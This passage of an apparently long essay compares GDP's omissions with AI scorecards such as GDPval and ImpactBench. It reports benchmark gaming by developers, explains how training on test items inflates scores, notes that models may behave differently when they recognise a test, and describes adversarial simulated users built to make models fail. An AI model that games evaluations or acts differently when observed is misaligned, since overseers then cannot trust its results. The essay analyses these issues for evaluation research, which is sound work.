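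The researchers calculated exposure by combining these concentrations with the number of people in each county, divided into 19 age groups. They did the same for crops, timber, buildings and scenery. They took the health effects from medical research, including a study that tracked death rates among people in nearly 200 cities.

The last step converts illness and death into money. Muller and colleagues valued each death at $6 million, an average from 28 earlier studies. Such studies look at how much money people accept in exchange for small risks. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $600 to take on a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they want $6 million for one expected death. Muller and colleagues then spread the $6 million over the years a person could expect to live, which gives about $265,000 a year for a 35-year-old man. The death of someone with ten years left therefore counts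 for less than half as much as the death of a 35-year-old man.

To find the damage from one source, they added one ton of a pollutant there, ran the whole model again and recorded how much the national damage rose. That increase is the shadow price of a ton from that source. They repeated this for every pollutant and source, producing 60,000 prices. An industry's damage is then:

damage = sum over all its sources and pollutants of (shadow price × tons emitted)

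If an extra ton of pollution from a power station did $5,000 of damage (an invented figure) and the station emitted 10,000 tons, its damage would be $50 million. This assumes every ton does as much harm as the last one, just as GDP values every loaf at the market price even though some buyers would have paid more. If the polluter had bought permits or paid pollution taxes, statisticians would subtract those payments from the damage, because they are already among its costs.

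The total came to $184 billion, and coal-fired power stations caused $53 billion of it. Early deaths accounted for more than nine-tenths of the coal damage. In seven industries, the damage was clearly greater than value added:

| Industry | Damage ($ billions) | Damage ÷ value added | If a death counts as $2 million | If every death counts as $6 million, whatever the age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid waste incineration | 4.9 | 6.72 | 2.31 | 16.75 |
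| Oil-fired power | 1.8 | 5.13 | 1.77 | 13.06 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 | 1.64 | 12.09 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 5.63 |
| Stone quarrying | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.76 | 4.47 |
| Marinas | 2.2 | 1.51 | 0.53 | 3.84 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.48 | 3.34 |

An eighth industry, steam and air-conditioning supply, was just over the line at 1.02.

The results depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to a death. At $2 million, only three industries do more damage than they add in value, and coal-fired power is not one of them. The ranking of the industries hardly changes, though, because the same assumption raises or lowers the damage estimates for all of them. A regulator could therefore use these figures much more safely to decide which industry to look at first than to decide how high to set a pollution tax.

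A ratio above one doesn't mean a country should close the industry. Sewage plants charge modest fees for a service that prevents disease, so their value added understates what they are worth. The study also counts the air pollution they cause but not the water pollution they prevent. For coal-fired power, Muller and colleagues conclude only that the government allowed too much pollution. At most plants, a permit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide cost less than the damage that ton did.

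The $184 billion leaves out water and soil pollution, noise, and damage by households, whose cars and light trucks did another $37 billion of damage. It also leaves out carbon dioxide, which was counted only in a separate calculation for power stations, where it added about $15 billion to the damage from coal. Subtracting the whole $184 billion from GDP would be wrong, because part of it is damage to crops and timber, and GDP already reflects that loss, as in the berry example.

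Damage accounts can also show that GDP understates progress. Muller estimated in *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy* that air pollution damage fell from roughly 30% of US output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. Before the Clean Air Act of 1970, GDP grew faster than output minus pollution damage. Afterwards it grew more slowly than that measure, because GDP did not count the improvement in air quality.

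### One index or a dashboard

All these methods need prices or something like them. Where there are none, one can put several indicators on a common scale, weight them and combine them into a composite index. The United Nations' Human Development Index does this with income, life expectancy and education. A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them.

A composite index is easy to report and can be used to rank countries, but the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose country A scores 0.90 for income and 0.60 for health, and country B scores 0.70 and 0.75. With equal weights, A ranks higher, by 0.750 to 0.725. If health counts twice as much as income, B ranks higher, by 0.733 to 0.700.

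The economist Martin Ravallion calls such measures "mashup indices", as Jones and Klenow note, and criticises their arbitrary weights. The weights also hide a trade-off between health and income. In the equal-weight index, a country can offset a loss of 0.1 in health with a gain of 0.1 in income. Everyone who uses the index accepts that exchange, usually without knowing how many dollars it treats as equal to a year of life.

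GDP is a kind of composite index that uses market prices as its weights. These weights come from what millions of buyers pay, so a statistician cannot easily skew them. But they reflect the preferences of rich people more than those of poor people, and anything without a price gets a weight of zero.

Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi favoured a dashboard of separate indicators for sustainability. They compared a single figure for current welfare and sustainability to a car instrument that adds the speed to the fuel left in the tank, which would not help the driver. A driver can run out of fuel at any speed, and a high total could hide a nearly empty tank. An average could likewise hide a disastrously low level on one measure, which no improvement elsewhere would make up for.

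If 20 indicators on a dashboard improve and 11 get worse, there is no single result to report, and a government can talk about only the 20 that improved. Newspapers will probably keep reporting GDP growth, which fits into a sentence. People who use a dashboard to make a decision also still have to choose how to weigh the indicators. Leaving that choice to them is little improvement unless they explain it.

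Publishing both would meet many of these objections, especially with several sets of weights. The dispute over weights matters less if a ranking stays the same under all of them, as the order of polluting industries mostly did. Readers should know whether a ranking changes with the weights before they rely on it.

### The defence that GDP only measures production

In response to the critics, many economists point out that GDP was never meant to measure welfare. Jorgenson (2017), in *Production and Welfare*, argues that its originators intended it to measure production, and that people misuse it because the national accounts contain no measure of welfare.

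GDP is good at the job it was designed for, which is measuring paid production. A government needs that measure to work out how much extra spending would offset a recession. If output falls by £100 billion, and each extra pound of public spending raises output by £2.50 once people have spent and respent it, the government needs to spend about £40 billion to make up the loss.

A government that relied on Nordhaus and Tobin's preferred measure of sustainable welfare instead of GDP would have seen no emergency in 1935, when the United States was still in the Depression. By their figures, conventional net output per person was 22% lower that year than in 1929, but sustainable welfare per person was 1% higher, mainly because the estimated value of leisure had risen.

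England (1997) nevertheless calls the defence "too facile", because leading economists do cite GDP per person as evidence about living standards. Nordhaus and Tobin admitted much the same about their profession. England is right, and I think the same is true of most public debate. A warning in the introduction to a report has not prevented this since 1934. The defence is a good reason to leave GDP's definition mostly alone, but not a reason to go without other measures. If Jorgenson is right about the cause of the misuse, the defence is a reason to produce them.

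### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

Countries calculate GDP using an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts. The 2025 revision keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition but gives more prominence to net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear on buildings and equipment and the depletion of natural resources. In its recommendations for the revision, the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024) called growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", to be used alongside GDP growth.

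The treatment of depletion is the bigger change. Singh (2025) explains that under the 2008 rules, statisticians recorded depletion as a change in the volume of assets, so it did not reduce measured income. Under the new rules, they record it as a cost of production, like the wear on a machine. Suppose a country's GDP grows from 100 to 103 while wear stays at 15 and depletion rises from 5 to 9. Net product grows from 85 to 88 under the old rules but falls from 80 to 79 under the new ones.

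This addresses the criticism about natural resources, at least for those that statisticians can value. Unpaid work stays outside the main total, but a United Nations draft chapter of the new rulebook describes complementary accounts with wider boundaries, which could include unpaid household work and ecosystem services.

The United Nations also took up the dashboard approach. In 2024 its member states agreed to develop measures of progress that go beyond GDP, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a limited set of indicators. The group's report, *Counting What Counts*, appeared on 7 May 2026. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the report proposes a conceptual framework and a dashboard of 31 indicators.

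The group's mandate was to "complement" GDP, and its report does not change how any country calculates it. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the group's recommendations include national initiatives to measure progress and more spending on statistics. Member states questioned the experts in June 2026. A week later, they held informal talks on the scope of the negotiations that would decide what to do with the proposals.

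## How far the criticisms of GDP apply to AI scorecards

OpenAI based the AI benchmark GDPval directly on GDP statistics, so it is possible to trace which of GDP's omissions the benchmark inherits. Other scorecards are only analogous to GDP, and the analogy holds better for some of GDP's design choices than for others.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain how OpenAI chose the tasks:

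1. The team took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, such as manufacturing, government and health care.
2. Within each sector, it looked for the occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation can rank high because it pays well or because it employs many people, so the final list includes lawyers but also order clerks.
3. It kept up to five occupations per sector that are "predominantly digital", meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. This left 44 occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year.
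4. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in total. An average task takes an expert seven hours.

Graders from the same occupation then compare a model's work with an expert's, without being told which is which. In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the expert's or better, and later models have scored much higher.

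Each task also has a dollar value, which is the time it takes an expert multiplied by the median hourly wage. A seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. This measures what the work would cost, not what anyone gains from it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares such values with the electricity AI systems use, notes that they are not measured GDP. Economic statistics determine which tasks are in GDPval but not their weight in the headline score, where a $300 task and a $3,000 task count the same.

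| | GDP | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid care and housework | Left out | Left out |
| Harm to people outside the transaction | Mostly left out | Left out |
| Who gains and who loses | Left out | Left out |
| Skills or resources used up | Left out | Left out |
| Manual work | Counted | Left out |
| Smaller sectors, such as farming and construction | Counted | Left out |
| Work that depends on talking to people or on private data | Counted | Left out |

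GDPval inherits the omissions in the first four rows from GDP and introduces those in the other three. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge most of the new ones. They also point out that each task comes with full instructions and allows only one attempt, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is.

According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), GDPval is meant to track how well models perform economically valuable tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted an early indicator because figures on adoption and GDP growth lag far behind the technology itself. OpenAI does not present GDPval as a measure of welfare, so it can defend GDPval as Jorgenson defended GDP. That defence has the same weakness, because people may still take a high score as good news for society. OpenAI's announcement also says that models complete the tasks roughly 100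 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but notes that these figures leave out the time people spend checking the work, asking for changes and fitting it into their jobs.

### GDP's design choices and their counterparts

The matches in the next table are inferences, because no published source appears to compare GDP and AI scorecards choice by choice. The last example comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, an independent version of GDPval.

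| Choice | In GDP | In an AI scorecard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Mostly what is for sale | What a test can get a model to do | GDPval covers only paid, mostly digital work |
| Weights | Market prices | Often the number of questions | One exam collection supplied 59% of the questions that Prandi and colleagues examined |
| Flow or stock | A year's output, not assets | Finished tasks, not the skills people keep | GDPval scores a legal brief, not whether a junior lawyer learned to write one |
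| Distribution | One total for everybody | One average for everybody | 79% of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed report mainly a pass or fail rate |
| Remedial spending | Repairs count as output | Fixing a problem earns points, whoever caused it | SWE-Bench tests whether models can fix software bugs |
| Single total | GDP growth | A place on a leaderboard | Claude Opus 5.5 leads GDPval-AA with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 |

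The criticism of GDP that applies most closely to AI scorecards is about weights. GDP gives pollution zero weight, and most leaderboards also give a model's energy use zero weight because nobody scores it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of benchmarks, cites Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument that this let very inefficient and deeply biased models reach the top of most leaderboards.

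AI scorecards also lack GDP's protection against double counting. Statisticians subtract the value of the wheat from the value of the bread, but people who average benchmarks have no such procedure. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looked for groups of benchmarks on which the same models tend to do well, and found GDPval in a group with three other benchmarks of practical work. Averaging these four with one science exam would give practical work about four-fifths of the weight, even if the scorecard's maker only meant to include five different tests.

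An average score can hide poor service to a minority of users, just as total income can hide poverty. For example, a hypothetical model that adequately answers 99% of requests from 90% of its users and 59% of requests from the rest would score 95% overall. A developer could publish both rates without running new tests if it knows which group each request represents.

The cancer specialists whom Denton and colleagues described are a good example of the difference between flows and stocks. A benchmark of finished work would have recorded their early gain in productivity but not their gradual loss of expertise. GDPval's tasks came from people with 14 years' experience on average, and its score does not show whether their successors will get the same practice.

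The criticism that GDP counts spending on repairs applies least well to AI scorecards. GDP can rise when there is more damage to repair, but SWE-Bench uses a fixed set of bugs, so a model's score stays the same however many new bugs AI-written code adds to the world's software. Revenue and usage figures would be closer counterparts to GDP, because both rise when customers need a company's model to fix problems that another model caused.

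### A toy scorecard

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each get scores out of 100 on three indicators. The third indicator is how well people who have used the chatbot at work for a year can do the same work without it. This is a societal indicator, at least when added up over a whole profession.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | 90 | 80 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90 | 86 |
| Users' unaided skill | 50 | 70 |
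| **Average without unaided skill** | **90.0** | **83.0** |
| **Average of all three** | **76.7** | **78.7** |
| **Average if unaided skill counts for 20%** | **82.0** | **80.4** |

A ranks first if the scorecard omits unaided skill. B ranks first if all three indicators count equally, but A ranks first again if unaided skill counts for only 20% and the other two indicators split the rest equally. The ranking changes when unaided skill has a weight of about 26%. Leaving an indicator out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the publisher of the two-indicator scorecard has also chosen a weight for unaided skill, but doesn't have to defend it.

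The choice of scale can also change who wins, even if skills and weights stay the same. Suppose nobody scores below 40 or above 90 on unaided skill, so the publisher rescales that range to run from 0 to 100. A's 50 becomes 20 and B's 70 becomes 60. With unaided skill still weighted at 20%, A now gets 76.0 and B gets 78.4, so B wins.

A publisher could partly address this by reporting the 26%. Readers who think that skill deserves more than about a quarter of the weight would then know that B suits them better. Reporting it wouldn't help with the choice of scale, which most readers would never notice.

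### Where the comparison fails

GDP can combine cars and bread because both have prices. Benchmarks have no common unit. One is scored by the percentage of correct answers and another by points from head-to-head comparisons, and no market sets an exchange rate between them. GDPval's wage-based values are an attempt at a common unit, but they cover only work that is already paid.

Economists could try to put prices on AI's harms, as they have for air pollution. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists harms they might price, including electricity and water use, worker displacement, misinformation and leaks of personal data, along with the difficulties of measuring each. Existing methods would cover much of the harm from electricity use, but nobody has a model that traces misinformation to its effects in the way that pollution models trace a ton of sulphur dioxide from a chimney to a number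 of deaths.

GDP also accounts for the quantity of goods sold, but a chatbot gets the same benchmark score whether a hundred people use it or a billion. This makes the omission of diffuse harm worse in AI scorecards than the comparison with GDP suggests.

Another difference is that GDP describes a whole economy, while an evaluation assigns a result to one model. If ten companies' models flood the web with articles and trust in the news falls by 10 points, a national statistic can record the fall without dividing it among them. A scorecard for one model would have to state that model's share of the fall, and there may be no correct figure, since readers might have lost just as much trust if any one of the ten had never existed. GDP's critics could repair many of its omissions by adding another account for the same economy, but adding another test to a model's scorecard won't work for a harm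 that can't be attributed to any single model.

Finally, AI developers test their own products and advertise the results, whereas statistical offices do not produce what they measure. Governments like good GDP figures and sometimes put pressure on the people who calculate them, but those people are not measuring their own products. Stuff (2025) reports that Meta appears to have adjusted versions of its Llama 4 model to do well on a prominent chatbot-ranking site. It also reports that OpenAI had access to the data behind FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which its o3 model did well. However, a competitor's model ranked first on GDPval when OpenAI published it, which is some evidence that the company did not design the benchmark to favor its own models.

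### The benefits that are missing

GDP leaves out benefits as well as harms, and free services are among the largest of those benefits. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures showing that 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users, or about 4%, had a standard paid subscription. The national accounts show no household spending on ChatGPT by the others. AI could even make GDP fall while people become better off. For example, if a chatbot correctly tells someone that they don't need to see a doctor, they save an afternoon, but GDP is lower because they didn't pay for an appointment.

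Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from AI chatbots in the United States, meaning what users gain beyond what they pay. They asked about 1,900 users in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the team calculated that the average user would need $124.50. The annual total is:

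$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value of generative AI at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion for July 2025, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. By comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025.

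These totals depend on a small group of enthusiasts. The median user in March would have accepted about $11. About 12% refused $500, and because the calculation counts each of them at exactly $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50. If all of them would also have refused $1,000, doubling the limit would raise the average to at least $184. The true surplus could therefore be much larger than $172 billion, but most users' shares of it would be small.

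Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis, since it leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and lost expertise. Their method even counts addiction as a benefit, because someone who has become dependent on a chatbot will demand more money to give it up. The survey also asks how much one person would need to be paid to stop while everyone else carries on. An office worker might want $500 because her colleagues would outpace her if she stopped alone, yet be happy to stop for nothing if they all stopped too.

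A scorecard that counts diffuse harms should also count diffuse benefits. Safety scorecards mostly list ways a model can fail, and capability benchmarks measure what it could do for people, not what it has done. Neither would record a million people each saving ten minutes on a tax form. A scorecard that counted the skill users lose but not the time they save would be biased against useful products.

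### Proposals that link GDP and AI

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) come closest to making this comparison in print. They argue that economies pursue what they measure, that GDP measures welfare incompletely, and that AI evaluators repeat the error by treating capability as success. They propose measuring AI's effect on six areas of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. A gain in one area could not make up for an unacceptable loss in another. In the toy scorecard, a minimum of 60 for unaided skill would rule out chatbot A whatever the weights. Setting a minimum avoids the dispute over weights, but someone still has to choose the minimum. Ruan and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in a field trial.

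Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would keep GDP as a partial signal. Evaluators would publish separate results first, and would publish any single score with its weights and a test of how much the score depends on them.

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index that adjusts GDP to monitor the effects of AI automation. The index takes GDP per person, reduces it when income inequality rises, and divides it by consumer prices. In all seven large economies Kandasamy examined, the index stayed below GDP per person from 2010 to 2026, and the gap widened after 2022.

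Much of that gap comes from an error in the formula. The formula uses GDP figures that already exclude inflation, so dividing by consumer prices removes inflation twice. If every price rose by 30% and nothing else changed, the index would fall by 23%. In Kandasamy's US figures, the increase in inequality lowers the index by about 3%, while the rise in consumer prices since January 2019 lowers it by about 20%. Kandasamy replies, correctly, that GDP's price index and the consumer price index cover different goods, but that justifies correcting only for the difference between the two price indexes.

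Other proposals would measure the AI industry more completely. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that trades with the human economy. For the United States in 2025, they add $164 billion of AI services to $110 billion of computing for research and training, then subtract $23 billion for the electricity and labour the island buys, which gives an "AI GDP" of about $251 billion. They suggest parts of this calculation could go into a satellite account beside ordinary GDP. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, note that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis already has such accounts for outdoor recreation and the marine economy. A policy brief from PIIE (2026), an American economics institute, urges statistical agencies to start measuring AI now.

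Korinek and McKelvey's method also brings benchmarks into the national accounts. To adjust for quality, they track the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell so fast that each year a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. With this adjustment, AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, at 2023 prices. That is about as much as the entire US economy produces in a year, and it clearly doesn't measure how much better off Americans became. They acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. If models improve faster on benchmarks than in useful work, the economic figures will exaggerate their progress too.

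These accounts would make AI's free services more visible, because Korinek and McKelvey estimate output from computing power rather than sales. They would do little to measure harm, because an hour of computing that produces fake news articles counts as much as an hour that produces medical advice. Coyle and Poquiz mention algorithmic discrimination as a cost that existing statistics miss, but carbon emissions are the only clear harm in their table of possible new indicators.

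### Goodhart's law and new indicators

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Strathern's version to benchmarks.

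Suppose a model can answer 70% of all questions in some subject, and a benchmark contains 100 of them. A developer who trains it on 20 of the questions it gets wrong can raise its score from 70 to 90, while its ability on new questions stays at about 70%. A similar gap can arise without cheating, because a company that keeps whichever version scores best will favour versions that happen to suit the test. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and it did. The training may well have made the model better at office work, but we can't tell from the higher score alone how much of the gain carries over to other tasks.

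*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that rules on documentation and audits do not account for the feedback that undermines evaluations once companies compete on the results. A new societal indicator would face the same pressure. If a scorecard gave chatbots points for discouraging emotional reliance, a developer could raise its chatbot's score by training it to end every personal conversation with a suggestion to call a friend, even if no users did so.

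Using several measures should help. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains that averaging measures with independent errors reduces the error, and that gaming all of them is harder than gaming one. With nine equally good measures, the typical error falls to a third of that of a single measure. But the errors won't be independent if the same language model grades all nine tests, since a style of answer that fools the grader on one test may fool it on the others. The paper also considers choosing tests at random, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them.

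Goodhart's law is not a good reason to leave societal harms off scorecards. Developers who compete on quality of work and refusal rates already have a reason to sacrifice whatever nobody scores, and even an imperfect indicator of users' skill would discourage them from sacrificing that skill, at least for a while. Goodhart's law does make it harder to choose indicators, though. A developer can easily influence a test of its own model's replies, so the results are easy to attribute to the developer but also easy to game. A national survey of trust in the news would be much harder to game, but the developer could plausibly deny that its model affected the result.

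## Testing model behaviour as an early sign of later harm

The easiest way to look for slow harm before a release is to test for behaviour that might cause it. If teachers think students will become less capable after a year of having a chatbot do their homework, a developer can measure in an afternoon how often its model does students' homework. The result is only as reliable as the teachers' theory, but the developer has it before anyone uses the model.

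### From an expert's concern to a score

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* turns such theories into scores in five steps:

1. An expert describes a behaviour and justifies, from published research, why it matters. The team also took behaviours from existing benchmarks, which brought the total to 26 benchmarks.
2. A language model drafts metrics from this material, and the team's own experts revise them. Each metric is a behaviour that a reader could find in a transcript. Of the 809 metrics, 460 describe something desirable and 349 something harmful.
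3. For every metric, a second model writes three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. In the team's example, a learner cannot decide between a design course and a programming course.
4. A third model plays the user for up to six turns. It has private instructions to make the tested model fail, and some moves planned in advance. At turn three, for instance, the learner might mention that enrolment closes soon.
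5. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. In the example, it looks for an invitation to weigh the courses against the learner's own interests. A list of pros and cons is not enough.

Six scenarios for each of 809 metrics, run on ten models, make 48,540 conversations.

Unlike a refusal rate, ImpactBench can give a model a bad score for a good essay if the student was supposed to write it.

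### How ten models behaved

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The table gives the averages for some of the areas ImpactBench covers.

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
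| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

In one of the conversations about learning, a simulated university student short of time asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the thesis and outline of a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it wrote the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay. It later refused to invent citations, so it kept to one rule of academic honesty even though it had done all the student's thinking.

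The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. Scores ranged from 59.2% to 75.1% for desirable behaviour, and from 29.8% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) to 68.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) for avoiding harmful behaviour. Much of the harmful behaviour is evidently avoidable with current technology.

The simulated users try to make the models fail, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. The team's experts rated a sample of conversations and found significant or extreme pressure in 70.9% of them. At least one group of metrics may also be faulty. Every model failed every conversation on the seven harmful behaviours that concern intrusion into people's planning, and the team wants to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models. Leaving out those seven metrics would raise the overall figure only from 53.1% to about 54.2%.

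### How far experts agreed with the judge

Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of conversations covering 18 metrics. In 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the automated judge. Chance would produce agreement about half the time on yes-or-no verdicts like these, so 83.3% is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The 83.3% figure may come from a very small sample. A majority verdict needs several reviewers, and only four of the 18 metrics had more than one reviewer, with nine conversations per metric. If the figure comes from those four metrics, it means 30 of 36 conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

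The experts also disagreed with each other. On the four shared metrics, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model had properly supported a student's learning. The models also did worst in this area, so the 16.3% may partly reflect a strict view of teaching that many teachers don't share. In 33 assessments of whether the sample conversations properly tested a metric, the experts answered yes 20 times, no three times and unsure ten times.

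### Benchmarks of agency and flourishing

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that the researchers think support people's control over their own lives. Each behaviour has 500 single-message tests. In the tests for "encourage learning", a reply starts with 10 points and loses 7 for giving the final answer, 4 for asking no guiding questions, and 2 to 5 for each of four other faults. Average scores ranged from 24.2% for asking clarifying questions to 42.1% for respecting users' unusual values.

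One of the six behaviours is declining to become the user's partner or a substitute for a professional adviser. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% on it, but the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Such behaviour can evidently get much worse while a model's abilities improve, and a developer that doesn't repeat the test may not notice.

Whether a low score is bad can depend on one's idea of agency. In the tests of unusual values, a simulated user might care more about palindromes than money, and the model loses points for steering the user back towards money. Some people, though, would want a friend to question that preference. Anthropic's models scored highest across the six behaviours combined but lowest on this one. Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to treat the scores as something to maximise.

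The Flourishing AI Benchmark, described in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), is broader and asks models 1,229 questions about seven areas of life. The best of the 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100. Six of the areas come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, and the benchmark adds a seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components, so a model's score depends partly on a disputed view of what flourishing includes, which no test can settle.

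Neither the Flourishing AI Benchmark nor ImpactBench measures societal harm. Hilliard and colleagues explicitly exclude job losses, environmental damage and risks that appear only when many people use a model from the Flourishing AI Benchmark. ImpactBench's "social" area concerns individuals' dealings with other people and institutions; for example, it tests whether a model gives someone sound legal advice. ImpactBench's seven environmental metrics test what a model tells people about the environment.

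### From six turns to a year

A low score predicts later harm only if models behave in ordinary use roughly as they do in the test, and if that behaviour affects people over time.

OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update of ChatGPT allow a rough check of whether test results predict a model's behaviour in real use. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the share of replies following the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% on an automated test of difficult conversations about mental health. The share that broke them therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* puts the drop in real traffic at 65%. Replies improved in both settings, but the test overstated the improvement. This is one update at one company, and OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

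ImpactBench also tested models without the instructions and memory that a finished product adds, which can change a model's behaviour substantially. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Six-turn conversations are too short to show how a chatbot behaves with someone who has talked to it every day for months.

There is some evidence for the second condition in the case of learning. Danry and colleagues (2023), whose work ImpactBench builds on, found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI system put its explanations as questions than when it just explained. Bastani and colleagues (2025) concluded from a study of high school mathematics that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. Both findings support the theory behind the learning metrics, but they don't establish that a model with a higher ImpactBench score leaves its users more capable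 a year later. For example, a student who gets only hints may switch to a chatbot that writes essays. The ImpactBench team leaves the question of long-term effects to future research.

A direct test would randomly assign people to the ten models for a year, measure their unaided skill at the end, and check whether the models with better scores had more skilled users. But however many people take part, the comparison has only ten data points, one per model. A correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so researchers could easily miss a moderate relationship. Giving people two versions of one model that differ in a single behaviour would be more practical. Sturgeon and colleagues propose something close to this, a randomised trial in education based on their learning tests.

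### Wellbeing tests in system cards

Developers run similar tests on their own models. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025, the updated model scored 97% on the company's new test of emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version, according to Windows Central. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If that share still holds among 1.2 billion users, it comes to 1.8 million people. The 97% score does not show whether those people have become less attached.

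More tests of this kind have followed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, has a section on a benchmark called MentalHealthBench and another on conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also has both sections.

None of these tests has a threshold that can stop a release. In the Astra card, OpenAI puts the mental health tests in a chapter on health, separate from the assessment under its Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses only the same three areas of ability, none of which concerns wellbeing. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports user wellbeing under "safeguards and harmlessness", apart from the evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table of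 contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) follows the same division for Anthropic's November models. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation covers only deliberate misuse.

Anthropic found that its June 2026 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models had. It released the models and dealt with the problem largely by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was sensible and much faster than retraining, but it applies only to Anthropic's own service. Other companies that build products on the same models write their own instructions.

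The cards also tend to compare a model with its predecessor, but a comparable result is reassuring only if the predecessor's was good enough. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's results on mental health as comparable to Opus 5's. On ImpactBench, Opus 5 avoided harmful psychological behaviour in only 51.5% of conversations. The two companies' cards and ImpactBench use different tests, so Opus 5 may well have done better on Anthropic's.

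While nobody knows how well an ImpactBench score predicts harm, blocking a release because of a low score would be hard to defend. A weaker rule would be easier to justify. It could require the developer to explain a drop as sharp as Claude's on social boundaries and to follow some users of the new model.

### Simulated groups

The tests described so far pair one simulated person with one model, so they cannot detect harm that arises between people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups whose members all need the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a single AI agent acts for everyone. In another, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message each other.

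In one scenario, four researchers want to run 92 computing jobs overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process), but the shared budget is only 100 million. Somebody has to decide which jobs to drop, and some matter more than others. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result.

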